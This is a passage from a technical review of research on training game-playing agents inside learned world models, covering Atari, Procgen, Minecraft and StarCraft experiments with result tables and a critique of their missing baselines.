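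The table shows the results for Pong, where returns range from −21 to 21, and the mean human-normalised score over all 26 games, calculated from the paper's per-game results.

| World model | Pong, original agent | Pong, new agent | 26 games, original agent | 26 games, new agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −5.5 | −20.9 | 0.81 | 0.27 |
| DIAMOND | 19.7 | −9.6 | – | – |
| TWISTER | 17.7 | −13.3 | 1.41 | 0.53 |
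| Simulus | 20.8 | −11.6 | 1.73 | 1.29 |
| STORM | 18.7 | −21.0 | 1.03 | −0.14 |

All five new agents lost badly at Pong. Across the 26 games, the new agent scored lower than the original in 23 games with DreamerV3, 22 each with TWISTER and Simulus, and all 26 with STORM. Lu and colleagues left DIAMOND out of this larger test because the two stages together took about 17 days per game on one GPU, so 26 games would have taken more than a year.

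The models differ greatly in ways the averages don't show. DreamerV3's average of 0.27 comes mostly from Krull, and without that game it would be 0.09. The new STORM agents scored exactly zero in 13 games and did worse than random play on average. In Pong, the STORM model often failed to respond to the agent's actions, which would make it nearly useless for training the agent.

Simulus did much better. Its new agents kept about three quarters of the original mean score and beat the human in nine games, compared with 13 for the original agents. This is some of the best evidence from Atari that an agent can learn offline from generated states, and it shows that the problem varies between models. Each result comes from a single training run and 20 test games, so the scores for individual games are less reliable than the overall pattern.

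Lu and colleagues also let an outside player, trained in real Pong, play inside each frozen model. The ball disappeared, changed direction for no reason or bounced incorrectly off the paddle. The rollouts looked consistent when the original agents played in their own models. Each model may have been accurate mainly in the situations that its own agent reached. This can be enough in refreshed-model training, where new play keeps correcting the model.

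To test this explanation, the researchers froze the models at different points in training and let the original agents continue learning. DreamerV3 and DIAMOND got worse, TWISTER was affected less, Simulus did not get worse, and STORM showed no steady pattern. Fresh data therefore accounts for only part of the gap between the original and new agents.

### Learning Pong from fixed recordings

In a second experiment, Lu and colleagues controlled the data more tightly by training all five kinds of world model on the same 100,000 steps of Pong, which they had collected while training DIAMOND. They then trained the same type of agent on the images that each model generated.

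They also tested a way to make the models draw the ball more accurately. An image-segmentation network marked the ball's pixels in every recorded frame, and the researchers added a second loss that covered only those pixels:

L_ball = Σₚ mₚ (xₚ − x̂ₚ)² / max(1, Σₚ mₚ)

Here xₚ is the true value of pixel p, x̂ₚ is the model's prediction, and mₚ is 1 on the ball and 0 elsewhere. The division makes the loss independent of the ball's size. Suppose a white ball covers four pixels of a black 64-by-64 screen. If the model leaves out the ball, the ordinary average error is 4/4,096, or about 0.001. The ball loss is 1, so even with a weight of 0.1 it adds about 100 times as much to the total loss.

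The table gives the average return in the real game over three training runs of each world model, with the spread after the ± sign.

| World model | Ordinary training | With the ball loss |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −19.2 ± 3.2 | −13.4 ± 1.7 |
| DIAMOND | −9.6 ± 4.5 | −1.0 ± 4.2 |
| TWISTER | −20.3 ± 0.9 | −8.3 ± 10.5 |
| Simulus | −16.8 ± 3.8 | −5.1 ± 5.7 |
| STORM | −21.0 ± 0.0 | −21.0 ± 0.0 |

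Adding an extra loss on the ball made four of the five models better for training agents. Because nothing else changed, this is stronger evidence than DIAMOND's own scores that small details can matter. The fifth model, STORM, did not improve, probably because a clearer ball doesn't help if the paddle doesn't respond to the agent's actions.

The experiment is not strictly offline, because for each model Lu and colleagues tried three weights for the ball loss and kept the one that gave the best score in the real game. This selection favours the version with the ball loss, particularly with so few runs. They also had to know in advance that the ball was the important object.

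Even the best agents lost slightly more points than they won. The DIAMOND agent whose training supplied the recordings finished with an average score of 19.7. The comparison doesn't include behaviour cloning or an offline learner trained directly on the recordings, so it can't show whether the generated images were more useful than the recordings behind them.

### A larger test with recordings of 26 games

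Jooyeon Kim ran a broader offline experiment in *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models* (May 2026). For each of the 26 games, Kim first trained an expert agent in the real game for up to about 100 million steps. The expert then played 100,000 steps for the recordings. At step i, it replaced its chosen action with a random one with probability

p = 1 − log₁₀(1 + i) / 5

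The share of random actions falls from 60% at step 99 to 20% at step 9,999 and almost zero at the end. These actions were meant to show the model what happens when a player makes mistakes. They make up only about 9% of the whole dataset, so the recordings are mostly expert play.

Kim trained a separate transformer world model for each game, froze it and trained a new agent inside it. On a scale where random play scores 0 and the expert scores 1, the agents' median score was 0.77 and their mean was 0.75. In Amidar, Gopher and Seaquest, the new agents beat the experts that made the recordings.

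These scores are not comparable with those on Atari 100k, because they are scaled against the expert's score instead of a human's. Both settings use 100,000 steps of play, but here the steps came from an expert that had already practised for millions of steps, whereas an Atari 100k agent has to discover good play within its 100,000 steps.

Kim mainly studied model size, varying the transformers from 2 to 96 layers (about 6 million to 300 million parameters) and measuring their prediction errors on held-out recordings. Larger models predicted better in 12 games and worse in six, including Breakout. In another six, small models were already good enough. In Pong and Qbert, the error first fell with size, then rose, and then fell again.

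Choosing the right model size also helped the agents. In Amidar, Qbert and Demon Attack, agents trained in the model with the lower prediction error scored significantly higher over 16 runs. In Kung-Fu Master, where a small model was enough, the choice of model made little difference. Researchers can measure prediction error on held-out recordings without playing the real game, so they can use it to choose a model for offline training. The comparison covers only four games.

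Kim also trained shared models on all 26 games at once, with up to about 1.2 billion parameters. Once these models were large enough to fit the training data, making them larger did not worsen prediction in any game. However, a model trained on a single game predicted that game better than a shared model of the same size. The agents' scores come from the single-game models, so they are not evidence that one shared model can train agents for all 26 games.

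Another network, also trained on the recordings, predicted the rewards. Kim chose the version that made the fewest false predictions of a reward, to guard against model exploitation. Agents tended to score higher in games where the reward network was more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.41. Some of the remaining gap to the expert may therefore come from the predicted rewards rather than the predicted frames.

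The main weakness is the lack of a baseline. Since about 91% of the recorded actions came from the expert, an agent that copied them might score close to 0.77, or higher. The results show that agents can learn from these frozen models, but not that they score higher than an agent that copies the recorded actions.

### JOWA, an offline agent for many games

*Scaling Offline Model-Based RL via Jointly-Optimized World-Action Model Pretraining* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) includes such baselines. Its agent, JOWA, is a single network that plays 15 Atari games and learns only from recordings. But the main version of JOWA uses generated states for planning during play rather than for training.

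The recordings come from the DQN Replay dataset, a standard collection for offline research. For each game, it holds five training runs of a deep Q-network, an early type of Atari agent, with 50 million transitions per run. The recordings follow the agent as it learns, so they include both bad and good play. Cheng and colleagues took a random 10% of the data from two runs, or 10 million transitions per game, which is 100 times the Atari 100k limit.

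JOWA compresses each screen into 36 tokens and feeds sequences of eight steps to a transformer. The transformer has two jobs. One is to predict the next screen, the reward and whether the game ends. The other is to estimate Q(o, a), the return that will follow if the agent takes action a after seeing screen o. The researchers train the network on both jobs together:

L = 0.1 · L_world + L_action

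L_world is the prediction loss. L_action compares each value estimate with the recorded reward plus the estimated value of the next state. It also includes a penalty that discourages high values for actions the recorded player did not take:

0.1 · [ ln Σₐ exp Q(o, a) − Q(o, a_recorded) ]

Suppose two actions each have an estimated value of 2. The term in brackets is then 0.69. If the estimate for the unrecorded action rises to 4, the term grows to 2.13, so training pushes that estimate back down unless the data supports it.

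When JOWA plays, it uses the world model to look two steps ahead. It considers only the actions with the highest estimated values, generates their results and scores each sequence as

r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² · maxₐ Q(s₂, a)

It then takes the first action of the best sequence. The table compares JOWA with other agents that the researchers trained on the same recordings. Scores are interquartile means, where 100% is human level.

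| Agent | How it learns | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-task behaviour cloning | Copies recorded actions | 32.9% |
| Scaled Q-learning | Offline reinforcement learning | 42.0% |
| Multi-Game Decision Transformer | Copies actions that lead to high returns | 49.8% |
| Elastic Decision Transformer | Same, with a variable history length | 50.2% |
| JOWA without planning | Offline reinforcement learning and game prediction | 50.8% |
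| JOWA with planning | Same, plus looking ahead during play | 78.9% |

With planning, JOWA scores 78.9%, well above the others. Without it, JOWA is about level with the two Decision Transformers, so nearly all of its lead over them comes from planning. Planning also slows play from 10.8 frames per second to about 1.3. It added 28 percentage points to the score of the full version, which has 150 million parameters, but only 2.5 points with 70 million parameters and 10 points with 40 million.

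JOWA's "78.9% of human-level performance" is an average over only the middle nine of the 15 games by score. Its median score was 45.6%, and it beat the human in six games.

#### Moving to new games

Cheng and colleagues then adapted JOWA to five games it had not seen. They gave it 5,000 transitions per game, or about four playthroughs, from the last fifth of the deep Q-network's training, when the network played best. On a scale where random play is 0% and the deep Q-network is 100%, JOWA's interquartile mean was 64.7%. The strongest competing agent reached 57.5%, and a copy of JOWA with no earlier training reached 18.1%.

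The earlier training helped, since the untrained copy scored far lower even after ten times as many updates on the new games. But the agent adapted by learning from recordings, so this result isn't evidence that it can learn a new game from generated states either.

#### The test with generated training data

One of JOWA's additional experiments tests training on generated data. To save time, Cheng and colleagues used six games and a network with 40 million parameters. In one version, the model generated half of the training data by continuing short recorded sequences for four steps while the agent chose the actions. For this version they also switched to the loss from COMBO, the method that lowers values on generated data.

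| Version | Score on six games |
|---|---|
| Standard JOWA, recorded data only | 112.3% |
| Without the game-prediction loss | 65.9% |
| Without the penalty on unrecorded actions | 63.7% |
| Half generated data, with the COMBO loss | 46.4% |

Adding generated data cut the score by more than half. Cheng and colleagues suggest that errors built up over the four generated steps and that the COMBO loss made the agent too cautious. Since the data and the loss changed together, the experiment can't separate their effects. Testing the COMBO loss with several proportions of generated data would help, but training was about ten times slower with generated data, and this experiment alone took 31 days.

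The second row shows that learning to predict the game is useful even if the agent doesn't train on generated states. Without the prediction loss, the score fell from 112.3% to 65.9%. To predict the next screen, a network must keep track of objects and their movements, and the value estimates can use the same information. Part of the drop may come from losing planning, though, because JOWA normally plans during tests and needs a trained world model to do so.

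### What a clean Atari test would compare

A clean test would use one fixed set of recordings. It would compare an agent trained on states from a frozen world model with the two usual baselines, behaviour cloning and an offline learner trained on the recordings alone. It would also need a second offline learner whose network also learns to predict the game, because otherwise a benefit from learning to predict could be mistaken for a benefit from generated states. All the agents except the behaviour-cloned one would use the same learning algorithm.

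The test would have to be strictly offline, and researchers should repeat it with different kinds of recordings. Copying works well when the recordings show expert play, while recordings of an agent as it learns contain more mistakes and more alternative actions.

The experiments above each include some of these parts:

| Experiment | Trains on generated states? | Behaviour cloning on the same data? | Offline learner on the same data? |
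|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues, frozen models | Yes | No | No |
| Lu and colleagues, fixed Pong recordings | Yes | No | No |
| Kim, 26 games | Yes | No | No |
| JOWA, main result | No | Yes | Yes |
| JOWA, generated-data test | Half | No | Yes, but with a different loss |

None of these five makes the full comparison. Only JOWA's last experiment compares generated with recorded training data, and there the generated data made the agent worse. Kim's experiment would be the easiest to complete because the recordings, frozen models and agents' scores already exist for all 26 games. Training a clone and an offline learner on the same recordings would show whether the generated states added anything.

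## Evidence from Procgen and Minecraft recordings

An experiment on Procgen trained an agent purely on generated states and compared it with both a behavioural clone and an offline learner trained on the same recordings, which none of the Atari experiments did. A Minecraft experiment measured the same agent before and after it practised in a frozen model.

### Procgen: practice on recorded levels, tests on new ones

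Procgen is a set of arcade games in which a program generates every level, so each game has practically unlimited layouts under the same rules. Researchers train an agent on recorded play from some levels and test it on others, where an agent that has only memorised its training levels will do badly.

*Imagined Autocurricula* used seven games, chosen largely because earlier offline methods had done poorly in them. For each game, the researchers recorded a million transitions on 200 levels, using a mix of expert agents, half-trained agents that scored about half as much, and random play. They then trained a diffusion model that closely follows DIAMOND, plus a network that predicts rewards and endings, and froze both. The new agent trained only inside the model and was tested on levels outside the 200.

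Each rollout began at a recorded frame and lasted between 5 and 22 steps, so the agent never practised on a whole new level.

What sets the method apart is how it chooses rollouts. Half the time it picks a random starting frame and a random length. Otherwise it replays a saved starting frame, preferring those with a high score and those it has not used for a long time. The score of a starting frame s₀ after a rollout of T steps is

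score(s₀) = (1/T) Σₜ Σ_{k≥t} (γλ)ᵏ⁻ᵗ max(0, δₖ)

Here δₖ is the reward at step k plus the value of the next state, minus the value of the current state. It is positive when a step turns out better than the value network estimated. For a three-step rollout with δ values of 0.2, −0.1 and 0.4, and γλ = 0.9, the inner sums are 0.52, 0.36 and 0.40, so the score is about 0.43. A rollout in which no δ is positive scores zero.

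The rule sends the agent back to states where it still underestimates what it can achieve. The risk is that it can also send the agent back to states where the model wrongly predicts a reward, though the real test scores suggest that this did little harm here. The scores are averages over three training runs, and the last row is calculated from the others.

| Game | Behaviour cloning | Best of five other offline methods | Imagination, random rollouts | Imagination, selected rollouts |
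|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | 5.31 | 5.12 | 5.36 | 6.20 |
| Ninja | 4.22 | 4.33 | 4.33 | 5.15 |
| Jumper | 3.92 | 3.84 | 4.11 | 5.78 |
| Maze | 4.03 | 4.32 | 4.62 | 5.41 |
| CaveFlyer | 3.12 | 3.04 | 3.02 | 3.87 |
| Heist | 2.10 | 1.82 | 2.19 | 2.91 |
| Miner | 4.68 | 1.11 | 4.55 | 5.61 |
| Average | 3.91 | 3.37 | 4.03 | 4.99 |

With selected rollouts, the agent beat every baseline in every game, scoring 17% to 47% higher than the best one. A CoinRun level gives 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing otherwise, so the average scores imply that the agent finished about 62% of the new levels, compared with 53% for the clone.

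The agents in the random-rollouts column also trained entirely on generated states, but on average they did barely better than the clone. Nearly all of the improvement came from choosing which rollouts to practise, which the baselines did not do. Testing an offline learner that replays recorded sequences chosen by the same score would show how much of the gain depends on generated states.

The clone also copied random and half-trained play along with the expert's, so a clone of the expert recordings alone might have scored higher. Even so, this is some of the best evidence that agents can learn from a frozen model of a game and beat agents trained directly on the recordings. Training took only about 10 hours on one consumer graphics card for each world model and four days for each agent.

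Three of the same researchers, Güzel, Bogunovic and Parker-Holder (2025), also tried generating extra data in advance in *Synthetic Data Is Sufficient for Zero-Shot Visual Generalization from Offline Data*. They first altered the recorded images to make them more varied, then trained a diffusion model to generate more data as compressed codes, and gave the enlarged dataset to existing offline algorithms. The work resembles Lu and colleagues' *Synthetic Experience Replay*, but with image-based tasks and tests in unfamiliar settings.

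Güzel and colleagues report significantly better generalisation and a smaller gap between training and test scores on Procgen and a set of robot-control tasks with camera input. Altering images often improves generalisation by itself, so the benefit of generating states should be measured as the gain from both steps over altering images alone. The method also adds generated data to the recordings, which is a weaker test than replacing them.

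### How Dreamer 4 learned Minecraft

Minecraft is much harder to learn from recordings. Each world is new, the player acts 20 times per second with a mouse and keyboard, and getting a diamond requires a long series of tools. The player chops wood, crafts a wooden pickaxe to mine stone, a stone pickaxe to mine iron ore, a furnace to smelt the ore, and an iron pickaxe to mine the diamond.

Hafner and colleagues trained Dreamer 4 on 2,541 hours of play by paid contractors, or about 183 million frames. The recordings include every mouse and keyboard action and a log of events such as crafting an item. Training had three phases:

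1. The world model learned to compress frames and to predict the next one from past frames and actions.
2. The researchers gave the same network a task as an extra input, such as "mine iron ore", and trained it to predict the recorded player's actions and the rewards for that task. This produced a clone and a reward predictor.
3. The clone practised in imagination. The researchers froze the main network and updated only the small parts that choose actions and estimate values.

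The third phase minimises this loss:

L = (1 − α)/|D⁻| · Σ_{D⁻} ln π(a | s) − α/|D⁺| · Σ_{D⁺} ln π(a | s) + β/N · Σ KL( π(· | s) ‖ π_prior(· | s) )

D⁺ contains the imagined states in which the chosen action did at least as well as the value network estimated, D⁻ contains the rest, and N is the total number of imagined states. With α = 0.5, the two groups have equal weight. Training makes the actions chosen in D⁺ states more likely and those chosen in D⁻ states less likely.

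The loss uses only the sign of the advantage. Hafner and colleagues chose this so that tasks with different reward scales count equally. It may also reduce one kind of model exploitation, because an action with a hugely inflated return changes the policy no more than one with a small real advantage. The drawback is that a tiny false advantage affects the policy as much as a large real one.

The last term is the behaviour prior, which compares the agent with a frozen copy of the clone and has a weight of β = 0.3. The comparison is asymmetric, so it penalises the agent more for taking up an action that players almost never chose than for dropping one they chose often. If there are two possible actions and the clone chooses one of them 1% of the time, an agent that chooses it half the time has a divergence of 1.61. If the clone chooses an action half the time and the agent cuts this to 1%, the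 divergence is 0.64.

Dreamer 4 also had help deciding what to do. Its rewards came from the event log, which marks when a player completed any of 20 tasks. During the final test, the agent followed a fixed sequence of 25 prompts, starting with ten logs of wood and ending with diamonds. Because of these prompts, it didn't have to work out that it needed a furnace, only learn how to craft one.

### What imagined practice added

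Hafner and colleagues tested each agent in 1,000 real games of up to 60 minutes. Each game started in a random world with an empty inventory. The table shows in how many games the agent obtained each item. Gemma 3 is a general model trained on images and text. The researchers adapted it to copy the recorded players.

| Agent | Stone pickaxe | Iron ingot | Iron pickaxe | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
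| Clone from scratch, no prompts | 8.8% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Clone from scratch | 53.8% | 4.3% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| Clone built on Gemma 3 | 76.7% | 22.5% | 11.2% | 0.0% |
| Clone built on the world model, no prompts | 38.4% | 1.2% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Clone built on the world model | 89.4% | 27.8% | 16.9% | 0.0% |
| Dreamer 4, after imagined practice | 90.1% | 39.5% | 29.0% | 0.7% |

Dreamer 4 made an iron pickaxe in 29.0% of games, against 0.6% for a clone trained from scratch. A clone built on the pretrained world model reached 16.9% without any imagined practice, which accounts for more than half of the difference. The pretraining presumably helped because learning to predict Minecraft also taught the network to recognise what matters in it. Part of the gain may come from extra footage, since the world model was trained on all the recordings and the clone from scratch only on the parts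 relevant to the tasks.

Practice on generated states then raised the rate from 16.9% to 29.0%. The comparison is well controlled because both agents share the same frozen network and recordings, and with 1,000 games each, a 12-point gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. In successful games, practice also cut the average time to get an iron pickaxe from the clone's 17.0 minutes to 13.3.

Task prompts mattered more than imagined practice. Without them, the clone built on the world model made an iron pickaxe in 0.1% of games, compared with 16.9% with them. Dreamer 4's result is therefore evidence that imagined practice can improve an agent's skill at each step of a known plan, but not that an agent can discover the plan offline.

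The diamonds are weaker evidence than the iron pickaxes, since 0.7% of 1,000 games is only seven games. The clone found none, but a clone with a true success rate of 0.3% would also find none in 1,000 games about one time in 20. Even human players got a diamond in only 15% of games in an earlier test that gave them 20 minutes to make a diamond pickaxe.

Dreamer 4 made an iron pickaxe in about 290 games but found only seven diamonds. It usually had more than 45 minutes left, so time was not the main obstacle. One reason may be that the recordings contain few examples of players seeking diamonds. Ryu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models*, sorted most of the same recordings by subgoal and found 153 hours of players gathering cobblestone but only 9.5 hours of them seeking diamonds. Another reason may be limited memory. The network's input covers only the last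 9.6 seconds, so an agent tunneling for diamonds has no record of where it dug before that.

The test lacks an offline reinforcement-learning baseline that starts from the same pretrained network but computes its returns from recorded sequences instead of generated ones. All the competing agents were trained by some form of behavioral cloning, so it is unclear how much of the 12 points came from generated states and how much from using rewards at all.

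### People inside the model

Hafner and colleagues also let a person play inside the world model with a mouse and keyboard. The player attempted 16 tasks, such as digging a pit, building a wall, riding a boat and going through a portal, and completed 14. The player completed five of the tasks in Oasis and none in Lucid-v1, both earlier Minecraft models. Oasis tended to finish buildings by itself, generating large structures after the player had placed a few blocks.

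An agent in training effectively looks for loopholes, though, while a person who wants to build a wall doesn't. The tasks were also short compared with a search for diamonds, which takes an experienced player about 125 times as long as the model's memory covers.

The model's most obvious flaw for an agent that has to craft tools is that items in its inventory menus can blur or change. Yet imagined practice improved the success rate most for iron ingots and iron pickaxes, which both require menus. The errors apparently did not stop the agent from learning, though they may have limited how much it learned.

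Most gameplay videos come without actions, so Hafner and colleagues also trained versions of the model on all 2,541 hours of video with actions for only some of it. They then gave each version the player's actions and measured how closely its predictions matched the real frames, on a scale from a model trained with no actions (0%) to one trained with all of them (100%). The version trained with 10 hours of actions scored 53% on peak signal-to-noise ratio and 75% on structural similarity. With 100 hours, the scores were 85% and 100%.

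They also supplied actions only for Minecraft's ordinary landscapes, then tested the model in the Nether and the End, two dimensions with different blocks and scenery that it had seen only in unlabelled video. It scored 76% and 80% there. These scores measure only the generated picture, and no agent was trained in the models given fewer actions. The results therefore show only that the lack of action labels may be a smaller obstacle to learning from internet video than it looks.

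### A stronger offline result without imagined practice

Mirror, a later system by Ryu and colleagues, has overtaken Dreamer 4 at finding diamonds after offline training. It uses two networks. A video planner takes the last few seconds of the game and generates the next 1.6 seconds as a competent player might play them. A second network infers the key presses and mouse movements that would produce that video. The agent carries out these actions, and the planner makes a new plan from the frames the real game returns.

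Mirror uses generated states to guide the agent during play, but the agent doesn't practise on them. Every plan starts from real frames, so errors have little chance to compound. Training involves no rewards.

In the offline version, the second network learned from about 3,000 hours of human play with recorded actions. Mirror found a diamond in seven of 128 hour-long games (5.5%). Dreamer 4 also found seven, but in about eight times as many games, and a difference that large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

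The cause of the gap is harder to identify. Mirror's planner has 14 billion parameters and started from a general video model by NVIDIA, while Dreamer 4 has 2 billion and learned only from Minecraft recordings. Ryu and colleagues also had to write their own program for choosing subgoals, because Dreamer 4's code isn't public. Their program reads the agent's inventory and health directly from the game and works backwards from the diamond to the next missing item. They took Dreamer 4's scores from its paper rather than rerunning the model.

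Ryu and colleagues attribute Mirror's lead to the way it divides the work. Its planner can learn both what to do and how the game responds from video without actions, whereas Dreamer 4 needs recorded actions to train both its policy and its world model. The experiment with 100 hours of actions weakens the argument about the world model, which apparently needs few of them, but the policy still depends on them because behavioral cloning can only copy recorded actions. A fair test would give both systems the same pretrained video model and the same subgoals.

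Mirror's image-compression network distorted small details, a familiar problem. It nearly erased the mouse cursor and turned item counts into other digits. Drawing a larger cursor and enlarging the row of items on the screen, in both the recordings and the test, solved this.

Agents can get further by practicing in the real game. OpenAI had earlier trained an agent, VPT, to copy human players and then improved it by reinforcement learning in Minecraft itself. The agent then crafted a diamond pickaxe, which takes three diamonds, in 2.5% of games lasting only 10 minutes. By Hafner and colleagues' count, this took 194,000 hours of real play.

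### Generated worlds with no original

Dreamer 4 models one game, while Google DeepMind's Genie 3 generates many kinds of explorable worlds. The company's *SIMA 2* (2025) describes an agent built on the language model Gemini that follows instructions in 3D games. The agent improved in Genie 3 worlds by learning from its own experience there.

This shows that practice in generated worlds isn't restricted to copies of a single game, but it is weak evidence about offline training. A world that Genie 3 invents has no original game behind it, so the agent's return can be measured only inside the model. The rewards also came from Gemini, as *Player-1* (Ouyang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out, so the agent could in principle exploit errors in Gemini's judgments as well as errors in the generated world.

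The agent didn't start from recordings alone either. Its main training combined human gameplay with reinforcement learning in real games, where programs checked whether it had completed each task. The main result of *SIMA 2*, about twice its predecessor's success rate in those games, therefore provides little evidence about generated worlds. According to Hafner and colleagues, Genie 3 also has too few controls for crafting in Minecraft, since it supports only camera movement and one general "interact" button.

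### Synthetic games with exact rules

Ouyang and colleagues programmed 16 simple 2D and 3D games instead of using learned worlds. The games exercise skills common to many commercial games, such as aiming, fighting, driving and finding a route. The agent sees only the screen, while the program tracks the true state and awards points by fixed rules. Colours, layouts, camera positions and control sensitivity vary at random.

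These games are synthetic, but their states are not generated in the sense used for Dreamer 4, because no model predicts them. There are therefore no prediction errors to compound or exploit, and the rewards are exact. The drawback is that the games aren't copies of Minecraft or anything else, so the agent has to learn skills that transfer.

Player-1 started from an open model with 9 billion parameters. Ouyang and colleagues first trained it to copy 16.4 hours of human play from 172 games, then let it practise in the 16 programmed games. They tested it eight times on each of 300 short Minecraft tasks.

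| Agent | Combat tasks | Harvesting tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| After copying human play | 12.5% | 6.6% | 10.5% |
| After practice in programmed games | 52.3% | 10.4% | 38.3% |

The overall gain is large, but about 95% of it comes from combat. Aiming and striking work much the same way in the practice games as in Minecraft. Harvesting depends more on Minecraft's own rules, which the agent doesn't learn from the practice games.

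Practice in a wider variety of games improved results. On a subset of 100 tasks, the success rate was 17.7% before practice, 39.3% after practice in two games, and 51.7% after the same number of episodes spread over all 16. Human examples also mattered, since an agent that practiced without first training on them reached only 16.7%.

Player-1's 38.3% isn't comparable to Dreamer 4's 29.0% for iron pickaxes. Player-1 attempted single tasks of at most about 1,000 steps, mostly fights, while Dreamer 4 had to complete a chain of more than 20 prompts, starting with an empty inventory. Player-1 also learned to fight in games with exact rules, whereas Dreamer 4 learned to craft in a model that sometimes gets the player's inventory wrong.

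## Evidence from strategy games

In a strategy game such as StarCraft II, unlike in Minecraft, the player faces a rival who plans against them. Both gather resources, build bases and train armies to destroy each other. Researchers have trained agents on generated states in mazes, simplified strategy games and small StarCraft battles. In two studies of full StarCraft games, learned models helped agents choose actions during play, but researchers did not successfully train an agent on generated states in either study.

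### Why strategy games are harder to generate

The next state of a strategy game depends on the opponent's action as well as the player's. If G stands for the rules of the game and b for the opponent's action, the transition function is

T(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b π_opp(b | s) · G(s′ | s, a, b)

A model trained on recordings learns the rules G and the opponent's policy π_opp together. The rules stay the same in the final test, but the opponent may change. Suppose an early attack wins unless the opponent scouts it, and the recorded opponents scouted it in 20% of games. In an accurate model, the attack wins 80% of the time, so the agent learns to attack early. Against a new opponent who scouts 70% of the time, the attack wins only 30% of the time, even though the model reproduced the recorded games perfectly.

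StarCraft also hides most of the map. Under the fog of war, players see enemy units only near their own. Two games can look identical to a player while the enemy builds an army in one and its economy in the other, and the player's view alone doesn't give a model enough information to distinguish them. Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues (2023) point out in *AlphaStar Unplugged* that players have to send out scouts and may need what they learn much later. In Atari games, the three previous frames usually provide enough history.

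A model is more likely to mispredict at least one unit when armies are larger. If it predicts each unit correctly 99% of the time and the errors are independent, it gets all 40 units in a battle right 67% of the time. It gets them all right for five steps in a row 13% of the time.

The consequences of an action can also take a long time to appear. In *AlphaStar Unplugged*, the agent receives a reward only at the end of the game, 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. An average game lasts 11 minutes, or about 15,000 steps of the game engine. Mathieu and colleagues keep only the steps when the player acted, about 1,250 per game. A 15-step imagined rollout would cover about 1% of these and would rarely contain a reward, so the training signal would come almost entirely from the value network.

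### How little millions of recordings cover

*AlphaStar Unplugged* is a Google DeepMind benchmark for learning StarCraft II from recorded human games. At each step, a player chooses a type of action, the units to carry it out, a target, and how long to wait before acting again. The researchers count about 10²⁶ possible actions per step, compared with 18 in Atari.

The dataset contains 1.4 million games by players in the top 22%, which amounts to more than 30 years of play and 3.5 billion training observations. Even if every observation showed a different action in the same situation, the recordings would cover only about one in 29 quadrillion of the possible actions. Many of these actions are nearly the same, such as sending a tank to one of two neighbouring points, so a network can generalise across them. But more recordings of the same kind may add little, since a clone trained on a tenth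 of the games did almost as well as the best one.

One agent in the benchmark, an offline version of MuZero, shows what a learned model can add. MuZero searches ahead in this model, which predicts compressed codes instead of screens. The agent uses the codes to estimate its chance of winning and to choose the type and timing of its actions. The table gives ratings on the Elo scale, which comes from chess.

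| Agent | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 1,380 |
| MuZero version, no search | 1,425 |
| Behaviour cloning, refined on top players' wins | 1,485 |
| Offline actor-critic | 1,548 |
| Offline actor-critic with an extra correction | 1,563 |
| MuZero version, search during play | 1,578 |
| AlphaStar, after practice in the real game | 2,968 |

Searching during play raised the MuZero agent's rating by 153 points, which corresponds to winning about 71% of games against the version without search. But when Mathieu and colleagues also used search during training, the policy collapsed to a few actions whose estimated values were too high.

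The researchers trained a new model to copy the actions that the search had chosen, then let the new agent search as well. This agent played worse with the second round of search than without it. They suspect that the search picks actions that are missing from the recordings and have estimated values that are too high.

The successful reinforcement-learning agents in the StarCraft benchmark made only one round of improvement to the recorded players' policy, using fixed estimates of how those players' games would end. When the offline actor-critic instead used estimates for its own changing policy, its win rate rose and then fell. That agent learned only from recordings, so repeated improvement can fail in StarCraft even without generated states. Training in imagination also improves a policy repeatedly using a model's estimates, so it may fail in the same way.

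The benchmark lets researchers choose settings by testing agents in the real game, so the results aren't strictly offline. Even so, every offline agent performed far worse than AlphaStar, which had trained in the real game and used far more computing power.

### The Dreaming Variational Autoencoder

In *The Dreaming Variational Autoencoder for Reinforcement Learning Environments*, Andersen, Goodwin and Granmo (2018) made an early attempt to train agents on generated states, with strategy games as one of the goals. Their model is a variational autoencoder that takes a state and an action and outputs the next state. They tested agents in Deep Maze, a maze game they had built for such research.

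The method works like this:

1. An agent explores the real maze and stores each state, action, reward and next state, and whether the episode ended.
2. The model learns to predict the next state from the stored state and action.
3. For every recorded step, the model generates a next state. The program stores it with the recorded action, reward and ending.
4. A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm learns from the new dataset.

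The method generates only the states, which avoids several common problems. In the published algorithm, each prediction starts from a recorded state, so errors don't compound. The rewards and endings always come from the real game. If a recorded player steps onto the exit and the model places the player one square away, the agent still receives the correct reward. But as with any fixed generated dataset, the agent can't try its own actions.

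The table compares agents trained on recorded states with agents trained on generated ones. A score of 100% means the agent found the shortest path, and 0% means it found no solution. A deep Q-network (DQN) learns the values of actions. TRPO and PPO adjust the policy directly, in small steps.

| Algorithm | 11×11 maze, recorded | 11×11 maze, generated | 21×21 maze, recorded | 21×21 maze, generated |
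|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 98.3% | 94.6% | 84.6% | 64.4% |
| TRPO | 99.3% | 96.3% | 92.1% | 78.9% |
| PPO | 99.4% | 98.7% | 96.4% | 89.3% |

Agents trained on generated states performed 0.6 to 3.7 percentage points worse than those trained on recorded states in the smaller maze, and 7 to 20 points worse in the larger one. In the larger maze, PPO needed 7,195 episodes to converge on generated states, compared with 2,904 on recorded ones, and DQN never converged. Andersen and colleagues suggest that visual flaws make one position look like many different states, which may be especially hard for an algorithm that learns values, such as DQN.

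The paper's introduction says that agents can learn optimal policies "using only generated training data samples". This claim is too strong, since the rewards were real, not generated, and the scores in the larger maze were well below 100%. The paper also reports only one average per case, with no measure of the spread between runs. TRPO and PPO normally learn from fresh play by the current policy, and the paper doesn't explain how they learned from a stored dataset.

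The model also needed training data from most of the maze. When Andersen and colleagues trained it on half the states of a 2×2 maze, its predictions had visible flaws. In larger examples, the player disappeared, jumped to another place or got stuck in unexplored areas. A 21×21 maze has at most 441 squares, so an agent can visit all of them, but no set of recordings could cover StarCraft as completely.

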